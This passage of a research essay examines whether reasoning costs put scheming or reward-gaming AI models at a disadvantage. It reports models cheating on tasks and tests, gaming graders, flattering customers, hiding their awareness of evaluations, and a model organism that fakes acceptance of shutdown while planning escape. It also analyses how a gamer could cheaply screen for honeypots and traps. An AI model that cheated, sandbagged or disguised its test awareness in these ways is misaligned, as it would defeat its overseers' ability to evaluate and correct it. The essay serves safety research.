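Other experiments varied the oversight. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked, and was to submit its work only if it succeeded. An automatic test for both requirements was out of service. In 2 of 77 runs, the model spoiled the dashboard's appearance, recognised that no test would catch this, and submitted the work anyway. Researchers then repeatedly reran one of these attempts from shortly before the model decided to cheat. When they added a notice that the test was working again, the cheating stopped. A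 notice that the test was still out of service had little effect, so the model was probably responding to whether the test was working, not just to being reminded of it.

In another task, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to set up a check for a particular kind of coding error and make its own work pass. The code already contained 258 such errors, and in 69 of 100 runs the model found a way around fixing them. It did this less often when told that a grader would inspect the check. The warning had less effect when the grader was a simple pattern-matching script than when it was a senior engineer.

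The same model was less sensitive to the exact size of the gain. Researchers gave it a programming task with six tests, one of which wrongly required the program to report that 7 is not prime. The model cheated more when an honest program would earn nothing than when it would earn five-sixths of the reward. But changing the amount of partial credit made no difference, so avoiding complete failure seemed to affect its behavior more than the number of points it would gain.

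Allowing models to skip tasks they can't solve can also reduce cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models a set of tasks in which one task's instructions were missing. Many models invented an answer that would satisfy the automatic check. When the instructions allowed skipping, the cheating rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok, which cheated 7% of the time. Permission to skip worked less well for coding problems with a faulty test.

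### How often agents cheat when they can

Several measurements from 2026 suggest that many agents are much less cautious than the gamer in the worked example. In CheatBench, Phan and colleagues gave nine agents difficult tasks in ten categories and planted opportunities to cheat. In one task, an agent had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata pointed to a file containing the answer. An agent was counted as cheating if it tried to read the file, not if it only noticed the metadata.

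Average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. An agent's rate could also vary greatly between categories. GPT-6 Sol never cheated in software engineering but always did in creative writing and professional knowledge work.

These planted opportunities are honeypots without a penalty. GPT-6 Sol took them at an average rate of 72%. A gamer that took the same share of the honeypots in the worked example would lose about 0.014 points per episode, nearly three times what it could gain by taking every real opportunity. An agent that behaved this way in training would score well below a cooperative model, and there would be plenty of misconduct to penalize.

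Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated no less in episodes where they suspected the task was testing their honesty than in other episodes. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, and opened the colleague's file in its next action. A vigilant gamer would have held back if it expected a penalty, though these agents may not have expected one.

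The wording of a task also affects how often agents cheat. In a chess task from an earlier test, the instructions asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues asked them instead to demonstrate their chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply. Some of the agents that used a chess program in the original version may have thought this was allowed. In CheatBench, adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it.

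Some newer rates are much lower. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon's rate is 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the tracker's lowest rate was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These last three models all had higher rates on CheatBench, so the rate depends on the tasks as well as the model.

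If a gamer took only 0.8% of the honeypots in the worked example, it would lose about 0.00016 points per episode. Even a small gain from real opportunities would exceed that loss. But a cooperative model would also take few honeypots, and a gamer that took so few might be missing most real opportunities too. To estimate d′, researchers would need to know how often an agent takes both real opportunities and similar staged ones.

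Cheating on subtler tasks is also common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, including a customer-service job in which the model had to share a link that let customers rate it. A model could improve its ratings by withholding the link from angry customers. Every frontier model they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with further reinforcement learning on reasoning gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. More reasoning effort also tended to increase gaming, but the effect was weak and varied by setting.

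Cheating also succeeds on tests that nobody designed as traps. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examines five public benchmarks for cases where an agent passed a task by deliberately exploiting a flaw. These cases are closer to real opportunities than CheatBench's planted files, because the cheating earned a pass.

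The rate of such cases generally rose with successive model releases before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though not at every step. The researchers didn't standardise the agents' access to the internet or to records of earlier code changes across the benchmarks, which may have made some of this cheating easier. If training environments contain similar flaws, more capable models could find and use more of them, which would raise the gamer's gain even if the grading stayed the same.

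## What the extra reasoning costs in theory

In the worked example, a vigilance cost of 0.001 points was enough to put a gamer with a d′ of 1 behind a cooperative model. That value was only an illustration. Carlsmith's speed argument gives reasons to expect some cost of this kind, and includes a rough estimate for one part of it. He divides a schemer's extra reasoning into three kinds:

- Deciding to game: the model works backwards from something it wants after the episode to the conclusion that it should score well now. This involves predicting what good scores will bring, such as protection for its goals or a later chance at power.
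- Checking whether to defect: the model judges whether it could escape or take over at this moment, while developers try to fool it with staged chances. It has to do this often enough, and accurately enough, to act when a real chance comes.
- Early undermining: while still under human control, the model may sabotage safety research, hide flaws in the code it writes or deliberately do worse than it can. It then also has to avoid discovery and keep its excuses consistent.

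A schemer can skip the early undermining, and a terminal gamer can skip both that and the decision, because it already wants reward. A terminal gamer also looks for chances to earn more reward, so a successful search makes up for some of the reward it loses by searching. A schemer that watches for a chance to escape earns no reward by finding one, so watching for one can only lower its score.

### Why checking may be harder than deciding

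To decide to game training, a model mainly has to notice that high scores protect its goals and could lead to power later. Carlsmith thinks this is plausibly quite easy. The model might not have to work out the strategy itself, because researchers have published descriptions of it. When Carlsmith asked OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 about "deceptive alignment", another name for scheming, it could already explain the idea in some detail.

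Checking depends on the details of each situation, and developers control many of those details. The would-be thief in Carlsmith's surveillance state might conclude fairly quickly that a theft would be worthwhile, but it is much harder to be confident that now is the time to attempt it when any opening could be a police trap. A schemer also has a lot to lose from one mistake, since a failed escape would give researchers a real case to study and warn others about. If a takeover needs several AIs, the schemer also has to coordinate with them. A model could store and reuse the decision to score well, but it may have to repeat the check whenever its circumstances change.

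A schemer that checks too much for hidden tests has less capacity for the task and may score worse. But if it waits too long to act, people have more time to make AI systems safe, perhaps with its own help.

Early undermining is harder still. Carlsmith compares it to spying on the Manhattan Project. A spy who only pretends to be loyal can do the same work as a loyal employee, but a saboteur has to do things no loyal employee would, without getting caught. Sabotage can also lower the model's reward directly, if graders notice that the work is worse. A schemer that avoids sabotage for this reason is harder to select against, but also less dangerous in the meantime.

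The people who worry most about schemers tend to expect all these disadvantages to be small. They think a sophisticated model could easily tell good opportunities from traps, and that human supervision would be weak enough for sabotage to succeed. The model would not attempt sabotage where it was difficult. Carlsmith agrees that deception can be easy for someone who greatly outmatches the other side, such as an adult playing Werewolf, a party game about hidden roles, against children. He finds the view less plausible for models only somewhat better than humans, especially if developers and their AI assistants test them constantly.

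### Ten steps in ten thousand

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through its layers in order, which is called a forward pass. Each layer needs the results of the one before it, so the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning can follow one another within a pass.

Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 serial steps (steps that must happen one after another). He supposes that deciding to game takes at least ten of these steps, and that the model doesn't start working towards reward until it has decided. Ten steps out of 10,000 is 0.1% of the computation, or roughly one layer.

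Carlsmith compares this with the parameters (weights) a schemer might save by having a simpler goal. Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so training could settle on one that takes few parameters to represent. Training has fewer options for a model that is meant to be honest, because its goal has to involve honesty. He assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, so a schemer that saved all of these would save at most 0.0001% of the total.

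The true saving could be much smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. It saves parameters only if its own goal is easier to connect to its motivation. Carlsmith gives the example of a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a million billion), each of which could have a distinct label of 50 binary digits. If each digit takes one parameter, pointing to the required goal instead of the simplest available one would take at most about 50 extra parameters.

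On the first set of numbers, the schemer's extra computation, as a share of total computation, is a thousand times its saving in parameters, as a share of total parameters. The two shares measure different things, so comparing them can't settle which model training favours without a way to convert one into the other, which Carlsmith doesn't have. He argues that it would be strange for such a small saving in parameters to outweigh a much larger share of computation, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". He also thinks both effects could be too small to matter if training has much slack.

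The 0.1% figure depends heavily on the kind of model. A network does many computations in parallel within each layer, so it might reason about gaming without delaying its work on the task. Models that write out their reasoning can also perform many more serial steps, because each new token can build on earlier ones. Over a 10,000-token episode, the network in Carlsmith's example could perform up to 100 million steps. If it decided once to game and remembered the decision, the ten steps spent deciding would be 0.00001% of the total. The figure stays at 0.1% only if the model has to decide again for every token.

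A model could also carry the conclusion from one episode to the next, but storing it in the weights uses some of the parameters that a simpler goal was supposed to save. Gradient descent might even keep the stored conclusion, "do well in training", and remove the long-term goal that led to it. Redwood Research similarly argues that reasoning about when to stop seeking high scores may deteriorate if a schemer never uses it in training. The pressure to reduce reasoning would then have turned an instrumental gamer into something close to a terminal one, which aims to score well for its own sake, rather than into a cooperative model.

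Carlsmith's estimate covers only the decision to game, not checking for hidden tests, so it can't be used as the vigilance cost, c. That cost could be larger, because checks depend on the situation and are harder to store. The estimate also isn't an amount of reward, which is what c measures.

### When computation costs reward

Extra reasoning lowers the score only if it takes something away from the task or the developers charge for it.

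Within a forward pass, reasoning about hidden tests can displace computational steps the model needs for the task. This matters most when the next token is hard to work out and the network has no spare capacity. Many tokens are easy, and for those the same reasoning might displace nothing.

Extra reasoning can exhaust an episode's limit on time or on the amount of text the model can work with. Suppose the limit is 10,000 tokens and a gamer uses 500 of them to watch for tests. It loses nothing on a task that needs 6,000 tokens, but it can't finish one that needs 9,800. If 2% of tasks need between 9,500 and 10,000 tokens, and each is worth one point, the gamer loses an average of 0.02 points per episode. It loses nothing if no task comes that close to the limit.

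Developers can also use a length penalty, which subtracts a little reward for every token. Vigilance then lowers the score even on easy tasks. At a penalty of 0.01 points per thousand tokens, 500 tokens of vigilance would lower the score by 0.005 points.

Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, similarly distinguishes limiting a program's maximum computation from favouring programs that use less on average. Under a maximum, a deceptive program can scheme on easy tasks, where it has computation left over. Favouring lower average use counts against scheming even on those tasks, because the program still uses more computation than an otherwise identical one that doesn't scheme.

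Slow reasoning might also be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to reward. According to a reply to a reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a length penalty disfavours slow reasoning only by lowering its reward, but a network's depth also limits how many steps it can perform in a row, and gradient descent may have some bias towards shorter chains of steps. Such a bias would not change the reward gap, but it could favour the cooperative model if it and the training gamer earned the same reward.

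### Cooperating by default

A gamer can save most of the work by cooperating as a matter of habit and looking closely only when something unusual catches its attention. Suppose that it spends 20 tokens in every 10,000-token episode on a quick screen for anything that looks like an opportunity. In 0.5% of episodes the screen finds something, and the gamer spends another 2,000 tokens on a careful check. Its average is:

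20 + 0.005 × 2,000 = 30 tokens per episode

That is 0.3% of the episode, whereas a careful check every time would take more than 20%. The table shows how the average changes with the share of episodes with a careful check. The last column uses the length penalty from above, 0.01 points per thousand tokens, and assumes vigilance doesn't otherwise affect the task.

| Episodes with a careful check | Average tokens on vigilance | Share of the episode | Reward lost |
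|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30 | 0.3% | 0.0003 |
| 2% | 60 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |
| 10% | 220 | 2.2% | 0.0022 |
| 100% | 2,020 | 20.2% | 0.0202 |

In the earlier worked example, 2% of episodes contained either a real opportunity or a honeypot. A gamer that checked exactly these episodes would lose 0.0006 points to vigilance. If its checks gave it a d′ of 2, it would gain 0.0022 points from gaming and finish 0.0016 ahead of the cooperative model. At a d′ of 1, it would gain only 0.00035 and finish behind it.

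Checking less often doesn't necessarily help the gamer. If the screen picks up only a quarter of the real opportunities and a quarter of the honeypots, careful checks fall to 0.5% of episodes. The loss to vigilance falls only by half, because the gamer still has to run the screen in every episode, while the gain from gaming falls by three quarters. At a d′ of 2, the gamer's lead shrinks from 0.0016 to about 0.00025.

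A 20-token screen misses opportunities that don't look unusual at first. A flaw in a grading program, for example, might become visible only after the model reads the program closely, which the screen wouldn't prompt it to do. Quick screening therefore suits a gamer that relies on flattery and other familiar tricks better than one that has to discover new hacks. Overlooking a honeypot does the gamer no harm, because it cooperates by default.

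Developers could make screening less efficient by adding suspicious-looking details, such as an unrelated unlocked file, to ordinary tasks. If these led the gamer to check 10% of episodes, it would lose about 0.0022 points, its entire gain at a d′ of 2. It could ignore weaker cues, but would then miss some real opportunities. The details might also distract a cooperative model.

A schemer that is willing to wait can check for hidden tests with even less computation. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) describes a program that behaves well unless it finds the factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to factor at present. This is a version of Christiano's example of a sign that developers can't fake. The program is slightly slower than an honest one, because it runs one extra check, and slightly more complicated. The post therefore concludes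 that it loses to the honest program on both speed and simplicity, though only "barely".

The post contrasts the program that waits for RSA-2048 with a deceptive program that stores only a simple goal and works out everything else afresh in each episode, including why it should cooperate and what its developers want. This saves space but takes much more time. Which program training selects depends on how strongly it favours speed over simplicity. The post guesses that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several wrong answers. That would put the second program at a disadvantage but hardly affect the one that waits for RSA-2048.

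Carlsmith points out that a schemer waiting for an unmistakable sign of an opportunity may not get one before it has helped people prevent a takeover. This drawback doesn't affect the schemer's training score.

### Interest in the work itself

A gamer might also do worse because it doesn't care about the task itself. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks. The other loves paperclips, and stacks bricks because he will eventually be paid a lot of money that he can spend on making paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first to be the better brick-stacker.

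The idea is that someone who loves a job develops many small tastes and habits that help them do it well. If a model's goals are a collection of such habits rather than a single aim attached to a general ability to plan, a model with a remote goal may have fewer useful habits. It would then be less skilled, a disadvantage that the formula for the reward gap leaves out because it assumes both models are equally good at honest work.

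Carlsmith gives the argument little weight. People get tired, want other things and discount distant rewards, and this, rather than passion, might explain the difference between the two brick-stackers. Many people also work very effectively for money or status. A gamer doesn't have to reason from its final goal every time it writes a line of code. As *The behavioral selection model* notes, schemers and reward-seekers could use the same fast, specialised habits as other models.

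It is also unclear how much the argument would help a cooperative model. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of proposals to favour fast programs, compares a worker who simply wants to do the task with one who thinks about why the boss asked for it, and from there gets the idea of winning promotion and replacing the boss. But a cooperative model also has to think about why people asked for something, since instructions are often incomplete. A model that loves the task for its own sake would have the greatest advantage, but it might continue when its developers wanted it to stop.

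### The mental effort of lying

Cotra doubted that people's difficulty with lying was much evidence about Alex, but Carlsmith thinks deception generally takes more thought than honesty. In his example, an innocent murder suspect only has to remember where they were that night, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep it consistent with everything the police might know.

Experiments support this in people. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies, with 3,307 participants in total, in which a computer measured how quickly people gave true and false answers. Lies took longer, by an average of 1.05 standard deviations after a correction for unpublished results. This is a large effect, though it varied a great deal between studies. It was smaller, but still large, when participants were told to avoid detection.

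A delay can be large in standard deviations but short in milliseconds. In *When deception becomes easy*, participants took 1,467 milliseconds on average to lie and 1,387 to tell the truth, a difference of about 6%. The delay may be hard to find in more natural conversations. Suchotzki and colleagues cite two earlier reviews, mainly of interviews, in which the average effects were 0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations. They attribute these small effects partly to poor measurement, since researchers often used stopwatches and didn't ask people to answer quickly.

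Practice might reduce the effort, and a model can get far more practice in training than any human liar. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* describes a continuing dispute over whether practice makes lying less effortful for people, but notes that no study had found lying to be faster than telling the truth.

Carlsmith suggests that deception is hardest when mental resources are scarce, and some research on interviews supports this. For example, liars are easier to detect when they are asked to tell their story in reverse order. But *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* reports an experiment combining lying with a memory task, in which a heavier mental load made true and false answers more alike. A tight computation limit might therefore affect honest and deceptive reasoning similarly.

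The comparison with human liars also applies to only part of what a gamer does. While a gamer copies the cooperative model, it can report its work truthfully and needs to invent a story only if someone asks about its motives. It has to lie mainly to cover up cheating. The human results are therefore a better reason to expect extra work from a gamer that cheats often than from one that mostly waits.

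### Training models to think less

If watching for hidden tests reduces a model's reward too little to matter, developers could try to increase that loss. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure, limiting their computation and making them plan in text that people can read. He also suggests more sophisticated traps, which would take more thought to detect.

Colognese describes ways to build a preference for speed into training. Developers could start with little computation per task and increase it slowly until the model performs well, hoping to find an honest program before there is enough computation for a deceptive one. They could also let a network give its answer from an early layer and penalise it for using later ones. A program that was already deceptive might get around this by delaying an essential part of the task until it had finished its other thinking.

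Favoring fast models also risks producing a worse one. The fastest way to do well on a fixed set of tasks may be to store the answers, which doesn't help on new tasks. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* quotes an argument by Hubinger that relates this to double descent. As networks get larger, their performance on new examples can first improve, then get worse around the size at which they can just fit all their training data, and then improve again. If a smaller network counts as a faster one, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one near the worst point.

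This objection assumes that size measures speed. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior* argues that developers could limit depth instead, since networks of different depths can perform equally well. Carlsmith also reports the AI researcher Rohin Shah's point that current models don't fit all their training data.

Even a successful preference for speed might not remove deception. On a varied set of tasks, the fastest program may search for a suitable method for each task. That search could favour simple methods, some of which might be deceptive. Hubinger has sketched a proof that this can happen, though *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* doesn't fully accept it.

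Carlsmith is more hopeful that a mild preference would be enough, because he thinks a schemer loses much more from the extra reasoning than it gains from having a simpler goal. But he warns that some of these measures come close to using less capable models. A strict limit on thinking also stops a cooperative model from checking its own work or considering what its developers meant. More realistic honeypots have less of this drawback, because a cooperative model doesn't need to examine them.

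## What test detection costs current models

Carlsmith's figure of ten steps in ten thousand describes a hypothetical network. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much more real models write when a prompt looks like a test, and whether models can recognise a test without writing about it. The measured increase in reasoning ranges from none to about 40%.

### Longer reasoning on test-like prompts

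Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, found some of the largest increases. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, the same tasks in two wordings. One resembled an exam, with formal headings and a request to show the working, while the other resembled an everyday request and asked only for the answer.

Exam wording lengthened the average reasoning on arithmetic problems by about 41%, from 886 to 1,249 characters at the medium reasoning setting and from 729 to 1,025 at the high setting. The extra text made up 29% of the longer reasoning. The researchers also tried other cues, such as telling the model that someone would review its reasoning.

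| Change in wording | Extra characters (medium / high) | Change in accuracy, percentage points (medium / high) |
|---|---|---|
| Exam wording instead of an everyday request | 363 / 296 | +2 / +12 |
| "Your reasoning will be reviewed" instead of "answer briefly" | 1,296 / 1,111 | −4 / +8 |
| Praise for caution instead of confidence | 547 / 546 | 0 / +13 |
| Exam headings in Urdu instead of everyday English | 493 / 145 | +8 / −13 |

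The longer reasoning had little effect on accuracy. The first row is based on 50 runs per condition and the other rows on 24, so a four-point change in those other rows is a single run. Accuracy also didn't reliably improve on the arithmetic problems where reasoning grew most.

Exam wording made the model worse at giving a bare number as its answer, by 42 points at the medium setting and 40 at the high one. In a code-repair task, it made the model more likely to put its repair in the required block, but the repairs were hardly better.

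At about four characters per token, an increase of 363 characters is roughly 90 tokens. The length penalty in the earlier example, 0.01 points per thousand tokens, would then reduce the gamer's reward by about 0.0009 points, close to the vigilance cost of 0.001 in the worked example. The largest increase, 1,296 characters, would reduce it by about 0.0032 points, more than a gamer with a d′ of 2 could gain from gaming. These losses assume the gamer writes the extra text in every episode. If it did so only in the 2% of episodes with an apparent opportunity, the smaller loss would average about 0.00002 points per episode.

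But much of the extra text probably has nothing to do with suspicion. The exam prompts asked for working and the everyday prompts asked for none, so a model that was only following instructions would also write more in the exam condition. The comparison between prompts that praised caution and their alternatives is somewhat cleaner, though the alternative wording favoured concise answers. To isolate suspicion, researchers need to change what the model believes about the test and keep the rest of the request the same.

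### Recognising a test without extra text

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study. Here the property was a visible sign of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

The researchers generated about 164,000 documents about a fictional company whose models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated, and trained Qwen3.5-27B on them. At first the model deliberated openly about the rule, and the sign appeared in 56% of the sampled reasoning. The researchers then trained the model on reasoning edited to leave out such deliberation. The sign then appeared in only about 0.5% of the reasoning, but the model still added it to its answers.

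We can check whether recognizing a test lengthened the model's output by comparing two prompts that were identical except that one stated the model was undergoing a capability evaluation and the other stated it was not.

| Prompts | Answers with the sign (test / not a test) | Median tokens (test / not a test) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 94.3% / 0.0% | 410 / 410 |
| Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 93.9% / 0.0% | 375 / 395 |
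| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.9% / 0.1% | 357 / 369 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 83.3% / 0.9% | 462 / 495 |
| Real users' requests (WildChat) | 62.1% / 0.2% | 826 / 876 |

On HarmBench, the model went from never adding the sign to nearly always adding it, with no change in median length. The median was shorter in the test condition for 14 of the 16 sets of prompts and longer for only one. Accuracy on MMLU and BBH was only 0.4 points lower in the test condition, and the model followed detailed instructions slightly better.

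A model can therefore act on the belief that it is in a test without spending extra tokens. This is easier than watching for hidden tests, because the instructions already specified whether the model was in a test. When the instructions did not mention testing, the model added the sign to 99.7% of MMLU answers but only 5.0% of HarmBench answers.

The model seems to have learned to recognise the format of a test question more than the purpose behind a request. It tended to add the sign on prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked that the question looked like a test question. On prompts where the original model had suspected that the user wanted to test it, the sign appeared in only 10.6% of answers, compared with 23.7% on other prompts. A gamer facing a possible honeypot has to judge the purpose behind the request, since a good honeypot won't look like a multiple-choice exam.

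The habit also carried over poorly to agent tasks. On AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out harmful tasks with tools, the sign appeared in only 6.3% of runs even when the model was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the difference between these tasks and the model's training examples. Many of the opportunities that matter to a gamer, such as a security hole in a grading program, would arise in agent tasks like these.

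### Three routes from a cue to behaviour

A sign that a task is a test can affect a model's behaviour in three ways:

- Stated: the model writes in its reasoning that the task looks like a test, and acts on this.
- Implicit: the written reasoning carries the influence but never mentions a test. The model might write about professional coding standards, for example, and bring them up only because the prompt looks like a test.
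- Internal: the cue changes the answer through computation inside the network, without passing through the written reasoning.

Stated vigilance takes tokens, while implicit vigilance may add none if the model would have written a similar amount anyway. Internal vigilance takes no tokens, but could displace other computation within a forward pass.

Researchers have separated the routes with a model organism that writes Python code differently when it is being tested. They trained a 49-billion-parameter version of Llama Nemotron on documents claiming that evaluators like type hints and ordinary users prefer simpler code. Type hints are optional notes on what kind of data a function uses. They make a convenient signal because they are easy to count and unrelated to safety.

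With reasoning switched on, this model used type hints in about 70% of its answers when the prompt announced an evaluation and 12% when it announced real use. In nearly all of the additional cases, the model also stated that it was being evaluated. When researchers told it to answer without reasoning, the rates were about 25% and 11%. The announcement therefore still affected the model's behavior when it didn't reason in writing, but much less.

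The researchers then took reasoning that mentioned an evaluation and had the model rewrite it until the mention was gone. About half of the resulting answers still had type hints, a larger share than when the model answered with no reasoning. They roughly estimated that the implicit and internal routes each accounted for about 15 percentage points of type-hint use after the rewriting.

Kroiz, Kocher and Hua, in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, also found more type hints under test-like prompts when the model did not reason. But their results suggest that written reasoning helps when a model has to work out its situation. When they told the model to decide before answering whether it was in evaluation or deployment, its average use of type hints changed by 35 percentage points with reasoning on and hardly changed with reasoning off.

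The silent routes can be much stronger in other models. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to use type hints more often in tests, then resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no stated awareness of being tested. One, a Nemotron model, still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in ordinary use. The other, a smaller Qwen3.5 model, still used them 65.3 points more often.

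If a gamer behaved like the Qwen model, counting the tokens in which it discusses tests would greatly overstate how many it needs to watch for them. A gamer more like the first Nemotron model would respond about half as strongly to tests if it stopped mentioning them.

A model may also respond more strongly to a suspected test if it states its suspicion. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports on experiments that *steered* a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Adding a pattern for recognising tests made the model act more as it would in a test, without a matching rise in how often it said it was being tested. When the model did state its awareness, the statement reinforced the change in behaviour. A gamer in the worked example might therefore save tokens by not stating its suspicion, but respond less reliably to the evidence it has.

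### Knowledge that every model already has

Models also distinguish tests from ordinary use without being trained to signal tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real users' prompts.

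At its best layer in each model, the probe scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of honesty questions did not state any awareness of a test. The probe's output on a prompt was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention a test in its response.

Two of the six models, both Olmo models, already had this distinction before any training on instructions or rewards. A cooperative model built from the same starting point would have it too, so it doesn't add to the vigilance cost. This supports Cotra's suggestion that a gamer could reuse knowledge that training gives models anyway.

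However, a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the distinction, because a classifier can pick up differences in style between test questions and users' messages that have no effect on the answer. Heidari and colleagues partly addressed this doubt by steering four of the models along the probe's direction. Steering towards evaluation raised stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore had some influence on what the models wrote, though this isn't evidence that they would use it to avoid honeypots.

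### What developers report

Developers' documents from 2026 describe a similar gap between what models recognise and what they mention. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the rate of spontaneous mentions was lower for Opus 4.6, at 2.3% compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

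Asking the model afterwards may suggest to it that something was a test, so the 45.5% figure doesn't establish how often it had noticed at the time. Internal measurements avoid this problem. Anthropic used them on a later model, Mythos, and found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns in its behavioural tests. In most of those turns, the model had not mentioned it.

If researchers count only explicit remarks, the drop in spontaneous mentions could lead them to underestimate how many tokens vigilance takes. But the drop could also reflect a real decrease, if newer models do the same work with fewer tokens. A real decrease would more easily explain OpenAI's finding that metagaming grew without longer reasoning.

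Developers may also have taught models to leave such remarks out. Anthropic accidentally let the reward depend on what the models wrote in their reasoning in about 7.8% of training episodes for Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7. If remarks about testing lowered the reward in those episodes, training would have discouraged them, whether or not the models still noticed tests.

### Charging models for their reasoning

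Carlsmith suggested putting models under time pressure to put scheming at a greater disadvantage. Developers already have a commercial reason to shorten reasoning, since every token takes computing time. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to shorten reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition maths problems.

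The details of each method determine whether a gamer would pay for vigilance:

- ThinkPrune cuts off any response that reaches a fixed limit and scores what remains, so vigilance can lose reward only on long problems.
- L1 gives the model a target length and subtracts reward for missing it in either direction. On an easy problem the model has to fill the space anyway, so it could use spare tokens for vigilance at no loss.
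- A group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem and gives correct answers more reward the shorter they are. Every token of vigilance then has a price.

The group penalty adds β × [0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)] to the reward for a correct answer, where β sets the penalty's strength. Suppose β is 0.1 and the responses range from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. A 20-token screen for hidden tests then lowers the reward by 0.1 × 20/1,000 = 0.002 points. This is ten times the loss under the length penalty used earlier, and nearly all that a gamer with a d′ of 2 gains.

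Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured whether the shorter reasoning still revealed what had influenced an answer, such as a user's political views or a colleague's wrong diagnosis planted in the prompt. They didn't measure vigilance. The models acknowledged these influences about as often as before, except under very heavy compression. A model can admit an influence in one sentence, so hiding it may barely shorten the reasoning.

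The researchers also tested how much each trained model's reasoning helped other models predict its answers to related questions. The reasoning helped less than before training in 11 of 15 training settings, but most of this loss came from the trained models answering less consistently, which no explanation could have fixed. In one setting, a group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and made it slightly more useful for prediction.

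In a second set of experiments in 2026, researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on maths, penalising length only when the answer was correct. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Here too, the length penalty did not make the hint's influence less visible. When the models changed their answer to match the hint, those trained with a stronger penalty were more likely to report that they had relied on it.

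The penalty did change how carefully the models worked. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens with one mistake in it. The original model usually went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with a length penalty, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once.

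Checking for hidden tests takes many tokens and usually finds nothing, so a gamer under a length penalty might replace careful checks with a quick impression. It would then lose less reward by checking, but its lower d′ would reduce what it gained from gaming.

### Removing the words without the behaviour

Length penalties act on all reasoning, so they can't show what happens when training specifically discourages thoughts about testing. Another group of researchers trained against such thoughts in two models that already behaved differently when tested. They removed remarks about testing or deployment from samples of each model's reasoning and trained the model to prefer the edited versions. They deliberately left the test behaviour itself out of the training examples.

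One of the models was a type-hint model like those above. Under a cue it associated with evaluation, reducing its stated awareness from 22% to almost nothing also reduced its use of type hints from 14% to 3%.

The other model, RogueQwen, hides a strong drive for self-preservation behind extreme flattery when it suspects a test. After two rounds of training, it said it was being tested in 67% of test responses, down from 99%, but it still flattered in 86–89% of its answers. In about 23% of responses, it flattered without mentioning a test. In some, it reasoned as if a shutdown were real and planned an escape, then cheerfully accepted being switched off in its answer.

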